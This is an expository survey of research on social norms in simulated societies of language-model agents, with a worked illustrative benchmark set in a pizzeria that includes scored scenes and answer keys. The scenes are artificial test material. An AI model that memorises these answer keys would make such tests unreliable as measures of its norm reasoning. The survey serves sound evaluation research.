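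These models are from 2024, and later ones don't always cooperate more. In a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. According to *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models trained for reasoning systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. *PAVE* also describes a 2026 extension of GovSim in which groups that elected a leader lasted longer than groups without one.

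### Breaking a rule for a good reason

*PAVE* is about when an agent should break a rule. Its agents live in a version of Smallville with traffic lights and hand-written traffic rules. Before an agent breaks a rule, the language model gives the violation a legitimacy score from 1 to 100. The score depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether a smaller violation would do, and whether a lawful alternative exists. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent has to comply. The model sets each threshold from the agent's character description, so cautious agents have higher thresholds.

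In one scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the way out leads through a red light. GPT-4o agents with the new system broke the relevant rule on 81% of opportunities, and rules unrelated to the fire on 2%. Ordinary Smallville agents broke the relevant rule on 12% of opportunities, and some queued at the red light during the fire. They had noticed the fire, but its importance rating averaged only 29 out of 100 because Smallville's ratings are weighted towards social events such as break-ups.

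In another scenario, agents who were late for a meeting saw other people jaywalk. Ordinary agents followed them 58% of the time, and agents with the new system did so 4% of the time. When the researchers removed only the threshold from the system, agents followed 39% of the time.

The program tracks the colour of the light and each agent's position, so it can establish exactly who broke a rule. It is less certain whether the violation was justified, because a language model assigns the legitimacy score. The researchers decided in advance that a fire is a good excuse and being 15 minutes late is not, which few people would dispute. But they also counted it as a success when agents obeyed an officer who held them back during the fire, and some people would say the agents should have run.

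A tester could compute part of this judgement exactly, because the simulation's route planner finds the shortest legal path between two points. A program could use it to determine whether a lawful escape existed and how long it would have taken.

### Convincing, but convincing about what?

Researchers often judge these societies by how believable they look. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers, and the full Smallville agents ranked above crowdworkers playing the same characters. This is good evidence that the agents stayed in character, but not that a real town would spread news or form friendships in the same way.

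Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many studies had no other kind of validation. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose. Older agent-based models had the same weakness, but a reader could at least inspect their rules. Language models make it harder to find out why an agent acted as it did.

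Critics also doubt that the agents differ enough from one another. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) write that language models tend towards an "average persona". In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 chose the same popular numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu, Peng and colleagues also reviewed 21 studies. Fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety than among people. Similar agents may agree on a norm more easily than a mixed group of people would.

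But Wu and colleagues don't reject the method. A group-level pattern can appear even when the assumptions about individuals are crude. For example, the house-moving simulation from the previous section produced segregated neighbourhoods even though its language-model agents were fairly uniform. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to broad group patterns when the agents vary too little. Ashery and colleagues instead defend their work by saying they never meant their agents to stand in for people. AI systems increasingly deal with one another, so it is useful to know what conventions they form.

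Another problem arises when information leaks between characters. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares conversations in which one model wrote both parts, knowing both characters' private goals, with conversations between two agents that each knew only their own. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral achieved the characters' goals more fully when one model knew both sets of goals. When the characters haggled over a price, that model always had them reach a deal, while the separate agents tended to walk away if a deal looked unlikely.

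If a single model writes a whole dinner party, the guests could converge on a norm in the same way, without any of them having to discover it. Smallville, the naming game and GovSim mostly avoid this by giving each agent its own memory, although the agents in a group usually all run on the same model.

### Agents that have read about the experiment

A model may also recognise an experiment from its training text and produce the expected result. According to Downes and colleagues, Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the naming-game results would look the same if the models were repeating what they had read, and Ashery and colleagues replied that the effect survives controls.

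The objection seems stronger against the agreement itself than against the preference for M over Q, because published studies of the game would lead a model to expect agreement. But the points and the agents' simple strategy also lead to agreement, so we can explain it without assuming that the models recognized the game.

Wu and colleagues warn that models can infer a scenario even after researchers remove the identifying details, so disguising an experiment may not be enough. In 2025 another team proposed the PIMMUR principles, which address this problem, and used them to re-run five published studies. The name stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Unawareness means that agents shouldn't be able to tell what the experiment is testing, and minimal control means that the prompts shouldn't push them towards the result. The café experiment does poorly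 on minimal control, because its prompts repeatedly direct agents' attention to norms.

Even a perfect match with human behaviour would not show why the agents act as they do. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, compare a teenager who deletes a post for fear of being judged with one who never thought of posting. Both stay silent, but only the first is responding to a norm. Kim and Boggust propose comparing agents' written reasoning with the reasons real people give, but they acknowledge that models can write fluent reasons that had no effect on their behaviour.

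Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that results should hold when irrelevant details of the prompt change. They often don't, as the previous section described, so some researchers now call for robustness audits before anyone draws conclusions about society. An audit requires a full description of the simulation, but Downes and colleagues found that none of the 28 published simulations they examined completely specified how it called its main language model.

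### Compared with written rules

Authored systems such as Versu and societies of language models are strong in different places.

| | Authored systems | Societies of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Characters choose from actions that an author wrote | Agents can try anything they can describe |
| Realism | Rules come from novels, films and the author's judgement | Conversation is fluent, but agents are often too polite and too similar |
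| Repeatability | The same choices can always give the same result | Results vary between runs and with the model and prompt |
| Checkability | A rule explains each recorded violation | A program can check positions, points and catches, but usually not offence |

Neither approach has much evidence that its norms match those of real groups. Language models are better at covering situations that no author planned for. If Daniel poured his wine into a plant pot, a Smallville agent could react, but in Versu an author would have to have written that action.

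Simulations with written rules are clearly easier to repeat. A Versu dinner costs little to replay, while repeating the café experiment 20 times would cost more than $10,000 at the researchers' prices.

### When a convention can become an answer key

Suppose Daniel, one of the six language-model diners from the first section who always praise the wine, criticises it one evening. An observer can report that this has never happened before, but can't tell whether he broke a norm, the praise was only a habit, or the norm is changing. The only evidence for the norm is the agents' own behaviour, which now includes Daniel's criticism, so a tester has no independent standard for marking him wrong. In Versu, the author would have specified in advance whether criticising the wine breaks a norm.

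A tester can avoid this problem by measuring the convention first and then testing an agent that took no part in it. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned when 95% of a group's recent interactions were matches, over a window of three interactions per agent. A tester could use the same threshold to confirm that a group has settled on M and record the result before introducing a newcomer.

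The points make M the correct choice for a newcomer who wants a high score. If a partner chooses M with probability *p* and otherwise chooses Q, the expected scores are:

```
choose M:   100p − 50(1 − p)
choose Q:   100(1 − p) − 50p
```

M is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.5. At 95%, choosing M earns 92.5 points on average and choosing Q loses 42.5. This answer doesn't depend on the newcomer, because the researchers set the points and measured *p* before the newcomer arrived. It shows which choice earns more points in this group, but it isn't evidence that choosing Q would be rude.

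To show that a norm exists at Ruth's table, the tester would also have to measure reactions. One scripted guest could criticise the wine while another did something equally unusual but harmless, such as holding the glass in the left hand. If the agents reliably objected to the criticism and ignored the glass, the tester could record "don't criticise the wine" as this group's norm and score newcomers against it. The tester would still have to decide what counts as an objection, preferably before seeing the results.

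The answer key also has to stay valid during the test. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their letter without outside pressure, and a single agent that kept to a different letter could switch a group of 48 Llama 3 agents to it. A newcomer that kept giving the wrong answer might therefore change the group's norm, making that answer correct. To prevent this, the tester can restore the group's original memories before each trial, or replace the residents with scripted ones, as in NormGym.

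## A worked test built from a social rule engine

With written rules, a tester can compute every answer before testing a model. Even so, no published study seems to have scored language models directly against Comme il Faut, Ensemble, Versu or Praxish. Searches of research papers and the web up to December 2026 found none, but they were not exhaustive. Treanor and colleagues were preparing a formal evaluation for *Slice of Life*, but it concerns how different prompts affect the dialogue.

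The following test is therefore an illustration. It has four weighted rules and four characters, so a reader can check every answer by hand.

### A quarrel in a pizzeria

Nina works in a pizzeria and is on her break. Her brother Tom is there as a customer, and so is Vera, who isn't related to either of them. Paul is Nina's coworker. When one character speaks to another, the program adds up a score for being kind and a score for being rude, then picks the option with the higher score.

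| When this is true | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The two people are family | Rudeness −3 | Published |
| The speaker is an employee on break and the listener is not an employee | Rudeness +2 | Published |
| The two people are family | Kindness +2 | Invented |
| The listener insulted the speaker within the past four steps | Rudeness +4 | Invented |

The published rules come from *Slice of Life*. The invented rules resemble features already in the game, where family ties are a reason for kindness and the software can check for recent rudeness.

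Suppose Tom insults Nina at step 3. Her scores towards him are:

```
steps 1–3:    rudeness  −3 + 2      = −1     kindness 2     kind
steps 4–7:    rudeness  −3 + 2 + 4  =  3     kindness 2     rude
from step 8:  rudeness  −3 + 2      = −1     kindness 2     kind
```

The rules wouldn't lead Tom to insult Nina, because his scores towards her are 2 for kindness and −3 for rudeness. The tester has to script the insult, much as a player of *Slice of Life* can override a character's inclination. If Nina is rude in return, Tom's rudeness score rises to 1, which is still below his kindness score of 2, so he acts kindly and the quarrel dies down.

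"Within the past four steps" needs an exact definition. Here, an insult at step 3 counts at steps 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the program counted the current step as one of the four, the insult would expire a step earlier and Nina would be kind at step 7.

### Will she be rude, and may she?

None of these rules forbids anything, so the tester adds one that does:

```
IF   X is an employee
AND  Y is a customer
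AND  X is rude to Y
THEN X has broken the norm
```

This rule doesn't change anyone's scores. The tester can therefore ask whether a character will be rude, and separately whether being rude would break the norm. All four combinations of answers occur:

| | Rudeness would break the norm | Rudeness would not break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Will be rude** | Nina to Tom at step 5 | Vera to Tom, just after he insults her |
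| **Will be kind** | Nina to Tom at step 2 | Tom to Nina at step 2 |

The test needs the scenes in the right-hand column. If Nina were speaking to customers in every scene, a model could get every answer right by always saying that rudeness would break the norm.

An author could also excuse employees whom a customer has just insulted. This would permit Nina's rudeness at step 5 without changing the prediction that she will be rude.

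### Eight scenes

The basic question in each scene is whether the speaker will be kind or rude.

| Scene | Kindness | Rudeness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina to Tom at step 2 | 2 | −1 | Kind |
| Nina to Tom at step 5, after he insults her at step 3 | 2 | 3 | Rude |
| The same at step 7 | 2 | 3 | Rude |
| The same at step 8 | 2 | −1 | Kind |
| The same at step 5, but Nina is not on break | 2 | 1 | Kind |
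| Nina to Tom at step 5, after *Vera* insults her at step 3 | 2 | −1 | Kind |
| Nina to Vera at step 2 | 0 | 2 | Rude |
| Vera to Tom at step 5, after he insults her at step 3 | 0 | 4 | Rude |

The tester should also ask about the social state, for example whether Nina is on break or who has insulted her in the past four steps, to separate errors about the facts from errors in applying the rules.

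Steps 7 and 8 test expiry. The insult's effect ends without anyone doing anything, so the change may be easy to miss. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) had GPT-4 predict how the state of text games would change. GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time when something significant changed, and it had particular trouble with changes that a character's action didn't directly cause. GPT-4 is now old, but expiry is a change of this kind, so it deserves its own questions.

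The scene with Vera's insult tests whether a model can keep the insult separate from how third parties are treated. This world has no rule about bad moods, although a real person who has just been insulted might snap at whoever speaks next.

Another third-party question is whether Nina becomes ruder to Paul after he insults Tom. Under the four rules, she doesn't. Many readers would expect her to defend her brother. Similarly, according to Johnson-Bey and colleagues, characters in *City of Gangsters* become less willing to trade with a player who they learn has wronged a member of their family. The tester could add a similar rule and ask again. A model that answers yes both times is probably relying on its own assumptions about family loyalty.

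Each question starts from the program's record of events, so a model's mistake about step 5 can't affect its answer for step 8. Ju and colleagues took the same precaution with opinions.

### Why was Nina rude?

The obvious explanation for Nina's rudeness at step 5 is that Tom had insulted her. The program can check this by removing one rule at a time:

| Rule removed | Kindness | Rudeness | Nina's choice |
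|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Rude |
| Family lowers rudeness | 2 | 6 | Rude |
| Family raises kindness | 0 | 3 | Rude |
| Breaks raise rudeness | 2 | 1 | Kind |
| Insults raise rudeness | 2 | −1 | Kind |

The insult and the break together made Nina rude, and neither would have been enough alone. The tester can ask a model to name every rule whose removal would have changed her choice, then compare the model's list with the program's.

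A harder version leaves out whether Nina was on break and mentions only that Tom insulted her at step 3 and she was rude to him at step 5. Would she have been rude at step 5 if Tom had been a stranger who had never insulted her?

The model first has to work backwards to infer that Nina was on break, because otherwise kindness would have outscored rudeness 2 to 1. It then has to keep that fact while changing the others. An employee on break who speaks to a customer she isn't related to scores 2 for rudeness and 0 for kindness, so the answer is yes.

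*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested this kind of reasoning with short programs, so running the code gave the correct answers. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect when they were shown the hidden value, but scored below half when they had to infer it from the outcome. A test limited to what would happen if Nina were off her break could therefore miss a serious weakness.

### Shortcuts that score 75%

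Four of the eight answers are "kind", so random guessing scores 50% on average and always answering "kind" scores exactly 50%. A rule-blind baseline uses the story but ignores the rules, and it can do better:

- "Be kind to family and rude to everyone else" gets six of the eight right (75%).
- "Be rude to anyone who has ever insulted you and kind to everyone else" gets five right (62.5%).

The tester should also run each model on the stories without the rules. If a model scores 75% either way, its score with the rules is no evidence that it used them.

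Eight questions are too few for a real test, because someone guessing at random would get six or more right about 14% of the time. A program can easily generate hundreds of versions with different people, jobs and timings. With enough versions of each scene, the pattern of errors becomes informative:

| Scenes the model gets wrong | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|
| Only step 8 | It never lets the insult expire |
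| Only step 7 | It lets the insult expire too early |
| Only the one with Vera's insult | It applies the insult to everyone Nina talks to |
| Only the one where Nina is not on break | It assumes she is on break, treats any recent insult as decisive, or forgets that family raises kindness |
| Steps 5 and 7 | It leaves out the break or the insult, or assumes that family members are always kind |
| All four with the answer "kind" | It ignores family, or always answers "rude" |

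Several patterns fit more than one mistake, so asking for the two scores as well as the choice would help tell those mistakes apart. In the scene where Nina is not on break, a model that wrongly treats her as on break would give 2 for kindness and 3 for rudeness, while one that omits the kindness rule would give 0 and 1.

The written scores show whether the model can state the calculation correctly, but they may not show how it reached its answer, since it could choose first and do the sums afterwards.

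### Hiding the rules

The model sees the rules in one version of the test, while in another it sees only examples of how characters behaved and has to work out the rules before answering. Comparing the two separates trouble learning the rules from trouble applying them. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *NormGym* by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm.

The hidden version can't fairly require exact scores, because different weights can lead to the same choices. Being family gives kindness an advantage of 5 points (2 more for kindness and 3 fewer for rudeness). A break reduces this advantage by 2 and an insult by 4. If the numbers were 3, 2 and 2 instead of 5, 2 and 4, all eight answers would stay the same.

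A model can learn from the choices that family outweighs either a break or an insult, but not both together. If it applies this correctly to new characters, it has learned everything it could from the examples about these cases.

### Nonsense names

Words such as "family" and "rude" may help a model guess the answers. To check for this, the tester can replace them with invented words throughout the rules and the story, which leaves all the scores the same. For example, the first rule could become "If two people are velks, each is 3 less inclined to morb the other."

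Studies of puzzles and games differ on how much such changes matter. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, 40 puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 27 with ordinary names but only 16 with meaningless ones, although the solutions had the same structure.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found only a mild decline when models had to work out future states of 35 games from formal rules. Replacing names with random strings of letters caused the least trouble, and replacing them with ordinary dictionary words that had the wrong meanings caused the most. A tester who renamed "family" as "enemy" would therefore test resistance to a misleading word as well as the ability to follow a rule.

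Random strings don't always hide what a task is about. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a disguised version of the famous block-stacking puzzle, and the model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement names. With random strings, the model recognised the puzzle and translated the strings back into the usual actions. Its reasoning then took about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other names.

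Nina's world is less famous, but two of its rules have been published. A tester should use several sets of names and report the range of scores, because a single set could make a model look much better or worse than it is.

### A family rule in reverse

In the reversed version, being family *raises* rudeness by 3. Nina's scores towards Tom at step 2 are 3 + 2 = 5 for rudeness and 2 for kindness, so she is rude before he has done anything. A model that relies on general knowledge of families will answer that she is kind.

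Models often fall back on real-world knowledge when a premise contradicts it, according to research cited in *The Illusion of What If* (2026). *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When the questions' rules contradicted ordinary facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger and newer models may do better.

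However, with the rule reversed, a model that always answered "rude" would get full marks. Family is the only source of kindness in this world, and it now adds even more to rudeness, so nobody is ever inclined to be kind.

The tester can fix this by scoring the two versions as a pair. The correct answer changes from "kind" to "rude" in four of the eight scenes. For these, a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%.

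A low score on the pairs could also mean that the model is bad at adding up weights, and the nonsense names help check for this. If a model does well with "velks" but badly with the reversed family rule, it can do the arithmetic, and its errors probably come from what it associates with the word "family".

### Saying the same thing differently

Paraphrases reword the story or the rules without changing the facts or the correct answers. If a model answers correctly when Tom "insults" Nina but not when he "is rude to" her, its score depends partly on the tester's wording.

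*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ToMi, a test about where characters believe objects are, and on ParaToMi, which rewords ToMi's story templates in a less straightforward way. OpenAI's o1 scored 95.2% on the original and 83.5% on the reworded test, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 65.5% to 74.0%. The samples of questions may have differed, so the wording might not explain all of the change in scores. A cleaner comparison would give each model the same scene in several wordings and count how often its answer changes.

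### Ties and narrow margins

When Nina speaks to Paul, no rule applies and both scores are 0. *Slice of Life* would break the tie by list order, and the Praxish of Dameris and colleagues would break it at random, so a model can't predict the choice from the rules alone. The tester should leave out such scenes or allow "the scores are equal" as an answer.

A narrow win is a valid answer, but it depends heavily on the numbers the author chose. At step 5, Nina is rude because rude scores 3 and kind scores 2. If an insult added 3 points instead of 4, the scores would be equal, and if it added 2, she would be kind. By contrast, Vera would be rude to Tom after his insult with any positive weight.

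The question about step 5 should be which score is higher under these rules, rather than what a person like Nina would do, because most people would say she could go either way, and in ordinary life they might be right.

The tester should also report accuracy by margin. A model that does well when the scores are 3 or 4 points apart but badly when they are 1 point apart may be using a rough idea of the situation instead of adding up the weights. To confirm this, the tester would need wide and narrow margins in otherwise similar scenes. In the eight scenes above, every 1-point margin involves an insult between family members.

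### When the story leaves out a fact

The program records that Nina is on her break, but the model being tested can use that fact only if the story includes it. A language model writing the story may leave it out. In one of the conversations that Treanor and colleagues generated, Claire is curt partly because she is on break, but neither speaker mentions the break. Someone who had only the dialogue couldn't apply the break rule.

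Timing is also easy to lose. "A little later, Tom came back to the counter" could mean step 7 or step 8, and the correct answer is different for each. Even simple templates can mislead. One prompt in *Slice of Life* includes the line "Edward has 1 more friend for Simon", which means Edward's friendship score towards Simon has risen by one point. A reader could easily think Edward had found Simon a new friend.

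StorySim, a program introduced in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), generates a list of events and uses a template to turn each one into a sentence. A language model can then polish the text to sound more natural. Keeping both versions lets the tester compare results. If the model being tested does well on the template text but badly on the polished text, either it has trouble with the prose or the polishing removed a fact it needed.

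Someone has to check which it is. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) describes a benchmark, SocialMindChange, whose generated dialogue was checked against the mental states assigned to the characters. For Nina's story, a person who hadn't seen the program's record could read the text and fill in a short form stating who is related, who works there, who is on break, and who insulted whom at which step. Any blank or wrong entry would point to a sentence that needs fixing.

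A language model can also fill in such a form. Zhou and colleagues built a parser that turns a story into a structured record of the situation and what each character does, observes and thinks. Adding this record to the original story improved results in 30 of 35 combinations of model and task. For o1 on the reworded stories, adding the record corrected 69 errors and introduced 10 new ones.

Those 10 errors are a reason not to use a parser's output as the answer key. The program behind Nina's world already has the true record, which most stories lack, so the tester can compare how a model does with the story alone, with the story and the parser's record, and with the story and the true record. If only the true record helps, the parser is probably missing something. If even the true record doesn't help, the model's main difficulty is probably with the rules.

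### Mistakes in the rules

The answer key can also be wrong because an author wrote a rule badly. The English version of the published break rule concerns a *customer* who comes to talk, but the logical version only requires that the other person is not an employee. If a courier arrives with a parcel and speaks to Nina, the program adds 2 to her rudeness, but a model that follows the English version adds nothing. The rules table for Nina's world avoids this mismatch by using the logical version.

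Similar mismatches appear in *Encoding Socio-Historical Exegesis as Social Physics Predicates* (DeKerlegand, Samuel and Leichman, 2020), which describes how literary historians wrote Ensemble rules for a virtual theatre set in eighteenth-century Paris. According to the paper, one rule makes a bourgeois man who has married a noblewoman look down on a bourgeois woman. The printed rule makes him look down on men too, but only on provincial people who are fond of him.

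Other mistakes don't show in the text. Suppose the author swaps the two people in the insult rule, so that the person who *gave* the insult becomes ruder. After Tom insults Nina, his rudeness score rises to 1 and hers stays at −1. Both remain kind and the program reports no error, but the key is wrong for steps 5 and 7.

Type checking, which the original Praxis language had and Praxish lacks, can catch errors such as a pizza where a person belongs, but it wouldn't catch this mistake, because Nina and Tom are both people. So the tester needs to work out some answers by hand before running the program. The authoring tool that DeKerlegand and colleagues built for Ensemble has a button for trying out a rule in a sample situation, which would also help.

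They also warn authors against rules so detailed that they hardly ever apply. A test can have a related problem even when its rules are simple. In the eight scenes, the rule that family raises kindness determines only one answer, the one where Nina is not on break. A model that ignored this rule would still score seven out of eight. To find such gaps, the tester can remove each rule in turn and count how many answers change.

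### Grading what a model writes

A program can mark an answer of "kind" or "rude", but it can't easily mark a line of dialogue. If a model plays Nina at step 5 and replies to Tom with "Lovely to see you too", a grader has to decide whether she is being sarcastic.

*Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (2024) froze a simulation at a chosen moment, had a model hold a conversation from there, and scored the share of goal conditions it achieved. Language models checked the conditions, much as they would answer reading-comprehension questions. For Nina, the conditions could be that the reply is rude, is addressed to Tom, and doesn't contradict the record. These conditions are easier to judge than overall quality, but a grader can still misread sarcasm.

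Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Suppose a grader judges 90% of replies correctly, whether or not they meet the condition. A model that succeeds 95% of the time would appear to score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to score 74%. The real gap of 15 points would shrink to 12. To estimate the grader's error rate, people should mark a sample of the replies without seeing its verdicts.

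Explanations are even harder to grade. *The Illusion of What If* notes that a response can sound plausible while skipping a step or reversing cause and effect, and that checking only the final answer won't reveal this. "Nina was rude because Tom insulted her" sounds complete but leaves out the break. Asking the model to choose from a numbered list of rules avoids most of the problem, because the program can compare the model's choice with the correct one. The tester can still collect free-form explanations, but should score them separately so that a grader's mistakes don't affect the exact results.

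## Whether invented rules stand for real social norms

Suppose a model answers every question about Nina's pizzeria correctly. To conclude that it would cope with the norms of a real workplace, a tester has to accept three premises:

1. The written rules fix the correct answer to each question.
2. A model can reach that answer only through norm tracking, which means keeping the social state up to date and applying the right norm to it.
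3. Norm tracking in an invented world draws on the ability that real norms require.

The first premise is nearly true by construction. The second depends on how carefully the tester builds the test, and the third has rarely been tested directly.

### Rules that don't describe anyone

McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2010) say in *The Prom*, a short paper on the prototype of their game *Prom Week*, that their model "does not seek to accurately model social cognition".

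This disclaimer is consistent with the first premise, which only requires the rules to give definite answers. A physics exam can ask how long a ball takes to fall on an invented planet with half the Earth's gravity, and a student who answers correctly can use the formula even though the planet doesn't exist. Similarly, a model that answers correctly about Nina can apply her rules, but it hasn't shown that it knows how real employees treat customers.

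The disclaimer weakens the third premise more. Nobody has shown that people decide whether to be rude by adding up weights, whereas real balls do obey the exam's formula. A model that adds the weights correctly may therefore be applying a formula that real people don't follow.

Rules also reflect the culture and genre of their author. Short points out that the absence of gay characters from Austen's novels doesn't mean that Regency England had no gay people, so an author has to choose whether to be accurate to the novels or to the period. Versu's rules follow neither exactly. A computer-controlled character normally keeps to the sexual orientation its author specified, but becomes open to another gender when a player's character of that gender makes an advance. Whether Mr Darcy would welcome an advance from Mr Bingley therefore depends on whether a person is playing Bingley. That rule gives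 players freedom, but it would be a poor test of knowledge about nineteenth-century norms.

A tester can reply that the model needs no knowledge of the period because the prompt states the rules. This works as long as the questions are about what follows from the rules, not what Mr Darcy would really have done.

### Asking people instead

Answers collected from many raters instead of a few authors would still reflect the raters' culture. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of everyday stories. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The project covers English-speaking North America, and 89% of its 137 workers identified as white.

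These rules often support different judgments of the same situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the dataset includes both a rule that injuring people is unacceptable and a rule that wanting revenge is fine. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, from almost nobody to more than 90%. To measure agreement rather than rely on these estimates, a tester could use the 400 rules that each have labels from 50 people. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) combines these labels with information about the labellers' gender, age and income.

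Forbes and colleagues trained neural models that scored between 0.28 and 0.91 out of 1, depending on which property of a rule they had to get right. Those models date from 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead built *NormBank* by giving US crowd workers a place and a behaviour and asking in what circumstances the behaviour would be expected, acceptable or unexpected. This produced 155,000 norms, many with exceptions that are hard to predict. For example, it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

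Ziems and colleagues say that agreement between workers is a poor measure of quality for such a creative task. They asked other people to review the entries instead, and a majority called only about half of them fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what people knew. One worker marked honouring ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians, and another, who probably didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

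Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging invented rules, but they provide evidence that at least some people hold the norm, which invented rules don't.

### Exceptions and disagreements

An author can easily write the waiter's exception into a rule, but the rule will still lack exceptions that no author thought of. Suppose a rule forbids criticising a host's wine unasked, and Daniel interrupts dinner to say that Ruth's wine tastes of cleaning fluid and nobody should drink it. The program records an offence, even though everyone at a real dinner would thank him.

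The tester can tell the model that the listed exceptions are the only ones. That makes the answer key fair, but it also tells the model not to consider unlisted exceptions, as people constantly do. This test therefore cannot measure how well the model recognizes such exceptions, and human judgement is the obvious way to measure that.

Real groups also differ in their norms, even when they have a lot in common. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated which kinds of comment 13 Reddit communities reward with upvotes. The forum r/askscience favours very supportive comments much more than its joking spin-off, r/shittyaskscience, does. Even describing a comment takes judgement. When three people at a time assessed comments for qualities such as politeness or sarcasm, they agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.56).

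A rule system can represent a disagreement if each character has a separate set of norms. The program could then compute whether Daniel was rude according to Ruth and whether he was rude according to Ines. But finding out how many real people agree with Ruth would require a survey.

### Remembering and calculating

The second premise fails if a model can find the answers without tracking anything, for example because it has memorised them. With only the name of a behaviour and a place, and no story to follow, GPT-5 produced estimates that accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings that Strimling and colleagues collected in the United States.

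The models' mistakes in that study also seem to have shared sources. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church 2.73 out of 9. People rated it 6.43, probably because they pictured hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 did not. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60.

Arbitrary norms like NormGym's, or a reversed rule like the one about Nina's family, stop a model from succeeding by memory alone. But they strengthen the objection that a model with the rules in its prompt is merely executing them. A spreadsheet could calculate whether Nina will be rude without any social understanding.

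The spreadsheet would succeed only because a person had already entered the facts. A model has to extract them from a story, notice when they change and decide which rules they trigger. Following a stated rule is also harder than it sounds. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 550 simulated scenes in which a model plans actions from a first-person image. In each scene, the model can reach an ordinary goal by following a familiar norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road.

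GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. When the prompt stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. As the prompts became more explicit, the models more often met either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other.

*NormAct* resembles an authored rule system more than a survey, because its designers chose the norms. Programs check most of the results, and GPT-4o-mini interprets what the model says in four of the 11 types of task. A human checker agreed with the scoring on 238 of 240 samples. Some of the norms are debatable. For example, models given a task involving a dish never washed it afterwards without being prompted, but stopping once the requested task is done is not obviously rude. Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms are not universal.

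They also gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Added to the prompt | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from *NormBank* | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts, without the norm | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

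Describing the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. Gemini 3 Pro apparently knew most of these norms already but had trouble noticing that they applied. Tests like Nina's do little to test this, because they include few irrelevant facts. The model is given the sentence "Nina is on her break", whereas a real newcomer has to pick that fact out of everything else going on in the restaurant. A tester could make the stories harder by adding many irrelevant facts.

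### When a model judges the conversation

Free conversations are hard to score with a survey or a rule system, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had pairs of characters talk while each pursued a private goal, such as getting a good price for a chair. A judge then scored each character on seven dimensions. The social rules score runs from −10 to 0, so a character does best by breaking none.

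People rated 200 of the conversations and agreed moderately with each other (0.503 on Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In conversations between models, GPT-4's scores for social rules had a correlation of only 0.33 with the average human score. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues consider GPT-4 a usable substitute for human raters mainly when it judges goals, money and relationships.

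Later studies report better agreement, but not about broken norms. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, agreement between human and model judges was 0.825 when scores were pooled across dimensions, where 1 is perfect. This is higher than the agreement on any single dimension (at most 0.732), perhaps because both kinds of judge usually score some dimensions higher than others. The sample contained too few violations of social rules for agreement about them to be informative.

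*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared the ratings of a model judge, which used *SOTOPIA*'s scoring, with the actual results of games. The judge agreed with the results in 92.5% of comparisons between players, but it could see how the games ended, and it gave nearly everyone a 0 for social rules. The agreement therefore shows that a judge can recognise who did well, but not that it can recognise who behaved badly.

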